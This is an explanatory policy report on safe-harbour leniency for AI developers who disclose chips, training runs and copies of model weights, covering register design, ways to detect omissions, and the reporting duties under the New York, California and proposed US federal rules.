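# Safe-Harbour Assurances and Truthful Disclosure by AI Developers

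## What is a safe-harbour assurance, and what would an AI developer disclose?

A safe-harbour assurance is a promise that a party who discloses something under stated conditions will escape a penalty or face a smaller one. Regulators in several fields use such promises to learn facts they would struggle to find by themselves. Governments that want to oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have the same difficulty, because AI developers know how many chips they run, what they have trained on them and where they keep the results, while officials mostly do not.

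Suppose a government orders an AI company to declare, within six weeks, its AI chips, the data centres that house them, the models it has trained and every place where it keeps a copy of one. While compiling the list, its staff discover that eight months ago one model passed the legal size for reporting and nobody filed the report. They also find two thousand chips in a leased building that an earlier filing left out. If the company declares both, it gives the government proof of violations that the government might otherwise never discover. Its choice will depend partly on the detection probability, which is the chance that the regulator finds an undeclared holding without the developer's help, and partly on what the regulator has promised companies that admit violations.

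*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) and *FLARE-AI* (2026) use "safe harbor" in a different sense, to mean protection for outside researchers who test AI models in good faith.

### What the developer would declare

Compute is the hardware that trains or runs AI models, or the amount of calculation done on it. That amount is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. New York law sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, and European Union law sets a lower one of 10^25. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second without pause would take about 3,200 years to reach New York's threshold; ten thousand such chips would take about 116 days. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) quotes Heim and Koessler's reasons for using compute as a threshold: it correlates with capability and risk, a developer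 can measure it early in a model's life, and outsiders can verify it.

A frontier developer is a company that trains models above a legal compute threshold. Under New York's law, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a company that has only started training but intends to pass the threshold already counts. The compute total also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training on an existing model. The company in the example could have slipped up by not counting these later rounds. Its first run of 8 × 10^25 operations needed no report, but later rounds added 3 × 10^25 and took the existing model over the threshold.

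Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) describes them for lay readers as the files that contain what the AI has learned. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a model as, at its core, a set of weights. Anyone who has the file and hardware to load it on can run the model. One model can therefore be in several places at once, so a list of models reveals little about who could run them unless it also gives the location of the copies.

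A developer's holdings are its chips, computing clusters, trained models and copies of weights. Its declaration is the statement of these holdings that it files with a regulator. A register is the official record in which developers or owners must enter themselves, their models or their hardware.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers could report, which shows how detailed a declaration might be. Developers would give only the government an inventory of training hardware, down to the networking equipment; the cloud providers and physical data-centre locations for training runs; and a description of current and upcoming runs, including their compute. Other material, such as reports of stolen or leaked weights, would also go to fellow developers and independent experts. The paper also identifies a gap in the American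 executive order of 2023, since revoked, which required reports on "the ownership and possession of the model weights" but never specified what those reports had to contain. A company under such an order cannot easily tell whether it must report a backup copy on a contractor's server.

Kolt and colleagues give four reasons why a developer might withhold information. Competitors could obtain commercially sensitive details. News of an incident could damage the developer's reputation. Disclosure could expose it to legal liability, and a duty to hand over test results might even discourage it from testing rigorously. Finally, it may not want to disclose if its rivals don't. A promise of leniency addresses the liability but does little about the other three reasons.

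### What each form of protection leaves open

The company with the unreported model has reason to fear a fine, prosecution, a lawsuit, bad publicity and stricter rules later. American and European lawmakers and regulators have already written separate assurances covering most of these.

A regulator can simply state that it will not enforce a rule. The European Commission did so in its questions and answers on the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of measures that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. If signatories did not fully implement every commitment at once, its AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". This grace period lasted one year, and the Commission enforces the Act with fines from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) contains a weaker version, that the office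 "will not necessarily consider" such signatories to have broken their commitments. A lawyer for the company in the example would notice the end date, the word "necessarily", and the fact that neither passage mentions a model that its developer failed to notify. These details raise the issue of commitment, meaning a regulator's ability to bind its own later conduct so that companies believe its promise.

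Reduced penalties are more definite, because the regulator can put a percentage on them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divides a civil penalty into a part for the gravity of the violation and a part that recovers what the violator saved by not complying. Under its Audit Policy, as its website described it in January 2021, a firm that finds, discloses and corrects its own violation and meets nine conditions pays none of the gravity part. A firm that meets all of them except systematic discovery, because it found the violation without an audit or a compliance system, pays a quarter. EPA may still collect the savings in full. If the gravity part were $400,000 and the savings $250,000, the firm would owe at most $250,000 in the first case and $350,000 in the second. A cap also limits the penalty, but it fixes the most a discloser can owe whatever the violation turns out to be.

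Such a discount covers only penalties that the authority granting it controls. Disclosure to EPA reduces federal penalties, but EHS Daily Advisor warns that a firm must settle violations of state law with the state. EPA also undertakes not to recommend criminal prosecution of firms that qualify, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The company in the example would probably fail one of EPA's conditions, which excludes violations that a firm found through legally required monitoring or auditing. The company found its missing report while compiling a compulsory declaration. A safe harbour attached to a compulsory register of AI holdings would therefore need a different rule.

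A bar on evidence limits how a disclosure can be used in court. American owners of certain firearms must register them, and under the U.S. Code's *Restrictive use of information*, a provision from 1968, prosecutors may not use the registration "directly or indirectly" as evidence against the person who filed it. The protection is strong but narrow. It covers only natural persons, not companies, and only criminal cases, so civil fines remain possible. It also covers only violations before or at the time of filing. If an AI law copied the text and extended it to companies, a developer that declared an unlawful use of its model and continued it the following week would not be protected for that week's use.

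A non-use commitment can go further. It is a binding promise that the government will not use disclosed information against the party who disclosed it, in court or elsewhere. A 2022 American statute on reporting cyber incidents, the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, comes close in one respect. It bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating a company, or taking enforcement action against it, with information about an incident that they obtained solely through the company's report to the federal cybersecurity agency. A regulator who hears the same fact from an employee may therefore still act on it. The bar also does not apply where a government body expressly accepts these reports as a way of meeting its own reporting rules.

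The same statute allows officials to use reports when writing new regulations. This leaves room for the ratchet effect, in which people hide information because an authority will use it to set harsher terms later. Even if a company escaped any fine over its leased building, officials might decide, based on a figure it reported, to require a licence for every such building.

People easily mistake confidentiality towards the public for protection from prosecution. Under the cyber-incident statute, nobody can obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests, and the agency must anonymise the victim before it shares information with outsiders. This helps protect trade secrets and reputation, but federal bodies may still use the reported information to investigate and prosecute offences arising out of the incident, and the text does not limit this to the intruder's offences. A separate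 clause keeps the report, and any papers created solely to prepare it, out of evidence. Records that existed for other reasons remain open to discovery, the procedure by which a court makes a party hand over documents. In the example, the company's form could never be used as evidence, but the purchase orders and server logs behind it could, and investigators who had read the form would know which ones to request. The firearms provision gives stronger protection on this point because it includes the word "indirectly".

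The protection offered by a shield against private lawsuits also depends on its exact scope. The cyber-incident statute blocks suits based solely on the submission of a report, so a customer whose data the intruders stole can still sue over the theft. Kolt and colleagues propose a similar safe harbour for AI, modelled on environmental and financial regulation, that would cover liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. A wider shield would also cover liability for the harm itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, discuss this wider shield for developers who submit to outside audits. They urge very careful scoping, because a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would give companies "something for nothing" and weaken their reason to prevent avoidable harm.

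Finally, a regulator can declare that a certain practice counts as compliance, or at least as a way to show it. Companies that follow the EU code may use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, but those that opt out of a chapter lose this benefit for the matters it covers. According to the European Commission, companies that do not follow the code may also face more requests for information. Such a rule gives a developer some certainty about how to comply in the future, but it does not excuse past violations, so the eight-month failure to report the model would still be a violation.

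### Three ways a disclosure can fail

A developer might not register at all. New York opened a portal for large frontier developers on 10 November 2026, and Infobae reports that the state can act against those that do not register, though a spokeswoman did not say how. A firm that trains models only for its own use can hide its absence from the list, which a firm with well-known products can hardly do. The Institute for Law & AI uses the term "unknown unknowns" for such hidden models, which might be dangerous and which officials know nothing about.

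Registered developers may still declare only part of what they hold. A declaration is complete if it leaves nothing out, which is different from being accurate about what it includes. A company could list 40,000 chips with correct serial numbers and omit another 2,000 in a leased building. Brundage and colleagues consider such omissions a central obstacle for auditors, who must satisfy themselves that nobody has withheld a material fact. It is hard to prove, for example, that no one has carried model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit assurance. Auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

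The remaining failure is a false statement, as when a developer reports 9 × 10^25 operations for a model that took 1.1 × 10^26. A false statement can do real damage, but it names a particular model, so an inspector can check that model's training records, whereas an omission gives the inspector no such starting point.

False statements and omissions can both be innocent. Kolt and colleagues recognise that developers may misreport inadvertently or deliberately, and would reserve legal sanctions for negligence and intent. Existing safe harbours treat these errors differently. The firearms provision excludes false information from its protection but doesn't mention omissions. EPA's online system automatically issues a notice that certain violations are closed without penalty. According to a National Law Review article, that notice is conditional on the disclosure being accurate and complete,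 with spot checks afterwards. If an AI regulator applied the same condition to the whole declaration, a company that disclosed an unreported model but omitted its leased chips would lose protection for the model too. That risk might push the company to declare everything, but it might also deter a company with untidy records from disclosing at all.

### The evidence available

Economic theory helps predict whether any of these promises would lead to fuller disclosure, because economists have worked out when a company gains by confessing. Laboratory experiments test this reasoning by varying the rules under which people decide whether to report. Other evidence comes from regulated industries and from amnesties for hidden assets and weapons. The law firm Goldberg Segalla cites EPA's count of roughly 28,000 facilities that disclosed their own violations between 1995 and 2020, but this count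 doesn't show how many facilities had violations and did not disclose them.

There is little direct evidence on AI developers, and there appears to be no controlled study comparing what they declare with and without a promise of leniency. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on measures such as whether they secure their model weights and run a programme to detect insider threats. Because these pledges were voluntary, the scores are evidence of whether companies keep their word, but only weak evidence of how they would answer a regulator who offered a lighter penalty. The wider record is also skewed towards what developers choose to reveal. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), most of what outsiders know about developers' practices comes from the developers' deliberate disclosures, and the rest comes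 from employees and other parties in exceptional circumstances. Outsiders therefore have very little information they can use to check what a developer left out.

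## How would a register of AI chips and model weights work, and how would omissions be found?

Officials can find an omission in a register only if they have another record to compare it with. Chips and models leave different records, and copies of a model may leave none, so the register's designers have to decide early what each entry describes.

| Entry | Who would file | What would force an update | What could stay hidden |
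|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Developer | New owner or new line of business | Everything the company holds |
| Training run | Developer | Plans for a run above the threshold | Smaller runs, and the later history of the model |
| Model | Developer | Release or further training | Models for internal use, if only release counts |
| Data centre | Owner or cloud provider | New or larger site | Who uses the chips, and for what |
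| Chip | Maker, seller and owner | Sale, move or failure | The work it does |
| Copy of the weights | Whoever holds the file | Copying, transfer or deletion | Any copy that the holder does not mention |

How often companies should file depends on how fast their holdings change. A quarterly list would miss little about chips, which may sit in the same rack for years, but it would miss a copy of the weights made and deleted within an afternoon unless the company also had to report each transfer or keep a log.

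The reporting threshold also determines what counts as an omission, so a company can legally leave out a cluster below it, even if officials would like to know about that cluster.

### The American proposal of 2024

In September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, proposed a reporting rule that covered large clusters and possession of model weights. President Biden had told the department to collect this information in his 2023 executive order. According to the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), both developers and cloud providers would have to report.

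The text in the Federal Register (2024) would require a company to notify BIS if it conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months. It would also require notice of any cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second and whose machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits a second. The duty would cover companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

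A cluster would have needed more than 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, to exceed the reporting threshold. The company in the earlier example has 42,000, so it would have had no cluster to report, and leaving out the leased building would have broken no rule. Yet at full speed its chips could pass 10^26 operations in about four weeks, and the company would then have had to notify BIS of the training run, though not of the hardware.

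It is less clear whether the company would have had to report its overlooked model. BIS counted fine-tuning as training and set the trigger at a run above 10^26 operations, but it did not say whether companies had to add up several runs on the same model. Neither the company's first run nor any of its later rounds passed the threshold alone.

Notices would be due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, each covering plans for the following six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. The company would have 14 days to resubmit a filing that BIS found incomplete, and seven days to answer any request for clarification. A company that had filed a notice and had nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing. The 14-day rule would catch blank answers, but an official could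 not tell from the form that an answer left out a building.

BIS had to ask about four subjects:

- current and planned training, and the security around it;
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave;
- other matters of safety, reliability or national security.

BIS would ask about weights only if a company had already notified it of a training run or a cluster. It would never ask a firm that had obtained a finished model from someone else and had no large cluster of its own, even though that firm could run the model.

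Two of the public comments BIS received bear on completeness. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* called compute a poor measure of risk, because a model trained with less compute may outperform a larger one, and recommended performance thresholds instead. This is a fair criticism of the rule's coverage, but a performance threshold would lose the early warning that compute provides, because somebody has to test a finished model first, and the developer usually controls the testing. The think tank also objected that it is often unclear who "owns" or "possesses" a model in open-source projects. Once anyone can download the weights, a list of copies has little purpose, and a single entry recording that they are public would probably be enough.

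In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) asked BIS to collect more information. Each company's first filing would summarise everything notifiable it had done up to that date, and companies would report unforeseen model behaviour within a week. Without the summary, a register might initially omit existing models. BIS had already sent known developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, so the omissions would mainly have concerned companies it did not yet know about.

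BIS promised to keep the answers confidential. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President collect information from industry for national defence. The Act prohibits publishing such answers unless the President determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. BIS did not promise to limit its own use of the answers or to treat companies leniently if their answers revealed a violation. It wrote that the information would help the government decide whether to stimulate development, invest in the defence industry or ensure adequate safeguards against theft and misuse. Rivals would not see a company's filing, but the government could still use it to demand more of the company later, which is the ratchet effect.

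President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The revocation ended the instruction to collect the reports but left unchanged the Defense Production Act, in which Congress had authorised presidents to demand such information by regulation or subpoena.

### Proposals for chip, data-centre and model registers

Chaudhry also proposed a register of large clusters that would list the individual chips inside them. Chip makers would report large sales and identify the buyers. Buyers would report large purchases, data centres would report the type and number of their chips, and developers would name the hardware on which they trained each model. The same chip could appear in four filings, and an omission would go unnoticed only if everyone who knew about the chip left it out. However, Chaudhry kept the executive order's definition of a cluster,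 which required the machines to be in a single data centre. A company could therefore avoid the register by dividing its chips between data centres.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a central register of serial numbers and owners for exported chips. BIS already holds licence applications and export filings, which show how many chips a buyer has received over time but not how many are in a particular building today. Its Validated End User programme approves foreign data centres in advance to receive controlled chips. These data centres must also keep inventory logs and report twice a year, so a small version of a chip register already exists.

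*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for. Chips controlled by one owner would be counted together even if they are in different places, so companies would gain no advantage by splitting them up. The paper defines a large cluster as thousands of high-end chips, but adds that a threshold in the hundreds of thousands may be more practical. A list of data centres would reveal little to a competitor, but declarations of use would contain weights and training code. The paper therefore proposes that companies submit these declarations through technology that lets a verifier run agreed tests without seeing the contents.

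A model register would instead rely on fines and checks by customers. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register each frontier model before deploying it and check the entry twice a year. The entry would give the model's size, training compute, data, general architecture, hardware, security standards and test results. Developers that failed to register would pay a fine set as a percentage of annual turnover. They would also lose customers, because businesses that use frontier models would have to verify that those models are on the register.

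The register proposed by McKernon and colleagues does little about models that a company uses only internally, because the company can argue that it has not yet deployed them. The proposal's summary list includes how a developer protects its model but not where the copies are. McKernon and colleagues compare their scheme with registers in other industries, including the American register of organisations that handle dangerous biological agents. Officials confirm the entries in that register through inspections and run background checks on key staff, so they do not rely on the filings alone.

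### Checking the declaration and searching beyond it

Baker and colleagues separate two tasks for a verifier. The first is to check that a company used its compute as it declared, and the second is to establish that it made no other large-scale use of compute, on either declared or undeclared chips.

Officials can look for undeclared work on declared chips by accounting for time. The example company's 40,000 declared chips supply 86.4 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. Suppose that its declared jobs explain 80 million of these hours and repairs another 2 million, which leaves 4.4 million unexplained. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula that converts such hours into compute:

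compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

At full utilisation and 10^15 operations a second each, the chips could have performed about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in the unexplained hours. That is too few to train a hidden model requiring 10^26 operations, but the same gap every quarter would add up to enough after seven quarters.

The sum is reliable only if the developer keeps its logs honestly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that verifiers re-run part of the declared work to check whether it produces the declared result. They would need a computing centre that both sides trust with the developer's secrets, which the paper calls "a tall order". Scher and Thiergart, like Baker and colleagues, write mainly about treaties, where a state may be helping to hide the violation. A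 regulator has an easier job with a company on its own territory, because it can demand documents and send inspectors without negotiating access.

Time accounting cannot detect chips that were left off the list. Neither can random sampling, however many serial numbers an inspector checks, because the serial numbers are drawn from that list. Sampling can detect declared chips that are missing from their racks. If 5% of the declared chips were missing, an inspector who checked 60 serial numbers at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

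Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because it relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities. The agency later began to use a broad range of information about a state's nuclear capabilities and to adapt its inspections accordingly. An AI regulator that spent its whole budget on confirming declared data centres would likewise risk missing undeclared ones.

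Baker and colleagues conclude that a company intending to hide something will choose the place where officials are least likely to find it, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly that of the weakest check. If officials would catch 90% of undeclared work in known data centres but only 20% of secret data centres, the company would build a secret one and have a 20% chance of being caught, unless the extra cost deterred it. This reasoning does not cover accidental omissions, because a company that forgot about a leased building did not choose it for secrecy, and ordinary paperwork may well reveal it.

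A company could also evade a reporting threshold by splitting work between undeclared chips and spare hours on declared ones. If it kept each part slightly below the threshold, neither check would detect a violation, even though the total would be almost twice the threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest setting each check at half the overall threshold to prevent this.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so officials would have to start counting in only a few places. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and advances in distributed training, which spreads one training run over many sites, reduce the need for a single conspicuous one.

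Officials can check a company's declaration against chip makers' sales records. Suppose chip makers report delivering 42,600 chips to the example company. The company declares 40,000 and shows that it returned 600 faulty ones, so officials ask about the remaining 2,000. If the company had instead rented those 2,000 from a cloud provider, this check would miss them, because the sales records would list the provider as the buyer. Officials would then need the provider's own filing, naming the customer. Chaudhry's cross-check between makers, data centres and developers is therefore more useful than any one of their reports.

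The balance is also weaker for chips that pass through several sellers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a few large distributors sell to many small resellers around the world, and that documents can be forged. They rate documentation checks as low in effectiveness, based on their judgement rather than tests. For customer checks, they suggest a computer system that would compare shipment records with submitted reports and list every buyer above a threshold whose report is missing. The same comparison, applied to a register, would reveal companies that had received thousands of chips and never registered.

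Inspectors can visit a site, compare serial numbers with the inventory and check that the machines run. The last step matters because labels can be copied. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace equipment already sent abroad, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. A stronger test would have a powered-on chip identify itself with the unique cryptographic key inside it.

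Avellar and Grunewald also propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and order the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. They argue that this would cause data centres little disruption, since operators already replace faulty chips. In one study of 1,056 chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year. A domestic regulator could do the same, but it would again test only the chips on its list.

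Large clusters use a great deal of electricity and give off heat. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.5 kilowatts, the company's 40,000 declared chips need 60 megawatts and the 2,000 extra chips in the leased building need 3. Power meters inside a declared data centre could help verifiers judge whether the claimed work fits the energy used, but a 5% measurement error could hide as much work as the 2,000 extra chips could do. Baker and colleagues therefore consider such sensors suitable where a small undeclared share would do little harm.

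Infrared and ordinary satellite images can help officials find an unknown site. The leased building would be hard to spot this way, since many ordinary commercial sites use 3 megawatts. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because a determined party could put a data centre underground, under water or in a building that looks like another kind of facility. But hiding a site in any of these ways requires suppliers and builders, and officials can examine their records or talk to them.

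### What employees can reveal

An employee can report a hidden chip, a false log or a copied file without any new technology. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting the people who build and maintain the data centres. They also warn that a violator might involve only a few carefully chosen staff, and that AI may eventually do more of the work.

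Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from public lists of notable cases. The cases ranged from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, half of them inside the organisation and half outside it. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside.

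Employees were nevertheless a slow source of information. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, it typically lasted about three years. A company could file twelve false quarterly declarations in that time. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and at least 13% received death threats. (Beri and Baker give ranges where the sources leave some cases unclear.)

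The sample cannot be used to estimate the probability of detection. Everyone in it succeeded in reporting, and most became well known, so it contains no employees who noticed something and stayed silent. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, along with the sample's small size. They think the sample's bias towards famous cases probably explains why only 13% sought anonymity.

Beri and Baker recommend anonymous reporting, legal protection, advice and financial rewards for AI whistleblowers, and an office with enough staff to sort through their tips. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Beri and Baker suggest a larger share for AI, unless the penalties are high enough for the usual share to make up for a lost career. The commission received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and rewarded 47 people, which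 gives an idea of the sorting involved.

A safe-harbour assurance would complicate such a reward, because an employee who was about to report the company for a share of the penalty would get nothing if the company confessed first and paid no penalty. The regulator could pay a fixed sum instead, or refuse leniency once an employee has come forward. Leniency for the company also leaves its staff open to prosecution. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing, and an engineer who had helped to leave chips off a declaration would want protection from prosecution as well as from dismissal.

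### What could start now and what needs new hardware

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the methods closest to ready, though they say it is unclear how well these would work. Physical inspections could also begin at once, according to Scher and Thiergart, if inspectors had access. Avellar and Grunewald list ten methods that they believe BIS, exporters or auditors could introduce within about a year, including document checks, video inspections, random returns and audits of how much compute cloud providers supply. They chose methods that need few extra officials because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology.

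The most advanced technical method on their list verifies a chip's location. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which answers with its cryptographic key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres. Developers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on the technology, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported advanced chips.

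If a chip on the register did not respond, officials would know which one to look for. The method cannot locate chips in warehouses or in transit, and owners can disguise a chip's location by manipulating the network. Scher and Thiergart add that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Reliable checks on what chips are doing will take longer to develop. One approach would have each chip keep a signed record of its work. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this, and cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in Intel's and AMD's relevant security technologies in 2024. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture, so fixing them might mean replacing millions of chips. Another approach would attach separate devices that read the traffic between chips or measure their power use.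 These could work with existing chips, but precise results might need one device per chip, and the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign neighbouring equipment. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years.

### Why copies of the weights are harder

Officials can detect missing chips by comparing the number made with the number they can locate. If a factory made 100,000 and they can find only 98,000, then 2,000 are unaccounted for. This check does not work for model weights because weights, unlike chips, can be copied. A developer that trained one model may hold one copy or fifty, and the purchase orders and electricity bills from training would be the same either way.

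Model weights are also quick to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A connection at 300 gigabits a second, the speed in the BIS definition of a cluster, would transfer it in under a minute. Baker and colleagues base their scheme on chips partly because stored data and algorithms take up so little space that officials would have to intrude much further to account for them.

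A register could still record where each declared copy is kept, who is responsible for it, and its cryptographic fingerprint (a short code calculated from the file). An inspector could recalculate the code to confirm that a declared copy is the declared model. But changing a single weight changes the code, so inspectors could not use the fingerprint to recognise an altered copy found elsewhere. A company also cannot easily prove that it has deleted a model, because an inspector who is shown an empty disk has no way of knowing whether other copies remain.

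Officials could instead try to control the places that copies might leave from. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep weights inside a data centre, and close monitoring of the centre. Baker and colleagues mention a stricter possibility, in which the weights stay encrypted and only chips with verified security features can decrypt them. A stolen or undeclared file would then be useless on other hardware. This would depend on security features that Baker and colleagues consider unreliable today, and it would not affect copies made before the system was in place.

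Chip records can indirectly give officials some help in finding undeclared copies of a model's weights, because nobody can use a copy without hardware. A company that served an undeclared copy to millions of customers would need thousands of chips, and the unexplained chip-hours might expose it. A few people running the model on a small number of chips would probably escape notice, and a backup that nobody runs uses no chips. For those copies, officials would have to rely on access logs, employees who saw the transfer and the company's declaration.

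## What do present AI laws ask developers to report, and what do they promise in return?

New York, California, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law that requires developers of the largest AI models to report to an authority. Developers must report mainly how they manage the dangers of their models and what has gone wrong. None of the four laws requires a list of chips or of copies of the weights, although the US federal rule proposed in 2024 would have required reports on large clusters and possession of weights. Before a company decides how much to disclose, its lawyers will want to know what each law requires it to file, what the penalty is for a false or missing filing, who may read the filing, and whether the authority may use it against the company.

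### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is the only one of the three state laws known to create a register. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the Act's whole text, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade news site, reports that large frontier developers must register by that date through a portal the state opened in November.

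A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York without a current disclosure statement. Section 1428, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, lists what the statement must contain:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
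- its main address and the address of each office in New York;
- its owners;
- three people whom officials can contact.

A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only those who own at least half, so one with no such owner would name nobody. The developer renews the statement every two years, or earlier if the model changes owner or the reported information changes materially. The company in the earlier example could fill its leased building with 2,000 chips without changing anything in its statement.

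The state office that runs the register could ask for more. Section 1428 lets it prescribe the form and require further information, and section 1429 lets it consider additional reporting duties that would serve safety and transparency. Officials could try to use these sections to request chip counts. A developer might object that section 1428 lists only corporate details, and that the examples in section 1429, such as follow-up information on incidents and copies of safety frameworks, have little to do with hardware.

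After notice and a hearing, the office may fine a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information. Eight months without filing would cost about $240,000, or about four hours of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. An unregistered developer would also owe its share of the office's running costs, which the state divides among large frontier developers. If a large developer fails to transmit a document that the Act requires, the Attorney General can sue separately for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act's wording seems broad enough to include the disclosure statement among these documents.

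A developer can stop the daily fine by correcting its mistake, but the Act does not reduce the fine for developers who come forward unprompted. The office "may" impose the fine, so it could be lenient, but it has not promised to be.

The Act's other reports concern safety. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. They must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Officials could learn from these summaries about models that no customer has seen. A developer that never made an assessment would have nothing to summarise, but it would risk breaking its own framework, which is also a violation.

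All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Theft of model weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that discovered a stolen copy which had not yet hurt anyone would normally have nothing to report. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company must report incidents but faces no fine under the Act if it doesn't.

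Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law. The office publishes a list of registered developers, without their contact details. It may pass incident reports and summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who brings lawsuits under the Act. Nothing in the Act limits what the Attorney General may then do with them. If an incident report showed that a developer had ignored its own framework, the state could use the report to seek a penalty. The Act gives private parties no new right to sue, but it leaves intact any right they have under other laws.

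Developers get some protection for honest mistakes. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, but excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception would help a company that underestimated a danger after careful testing. It would not excuse a missing report, and it does not apply to false information in the disclosure statement.

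### California and Illinois

New York took most of its reporting duties from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same definition of an incident. California doesn't require a registration statement, so officials must work out which companies the law covers. Developers there have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York. A large developer in California may also set its own reasonable schedule for sending internal-use summaries, whereas New York's office must agree to any schedule other than the quarterly one.

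Neither state requires developers to disclose a model's training compute, even though compute determines whether the law applies. The report that a developer publishes with a new model includes details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. In the example, the company's later rounds of training took its model past 10^26 operations. If the company forgot to count those rounds, no figure in its filings would reveal the error.

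The California Legislature softened SB 53 before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added an exception for false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Employees are still protected when they report a serious danger to the public or a violation of SB 53 to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

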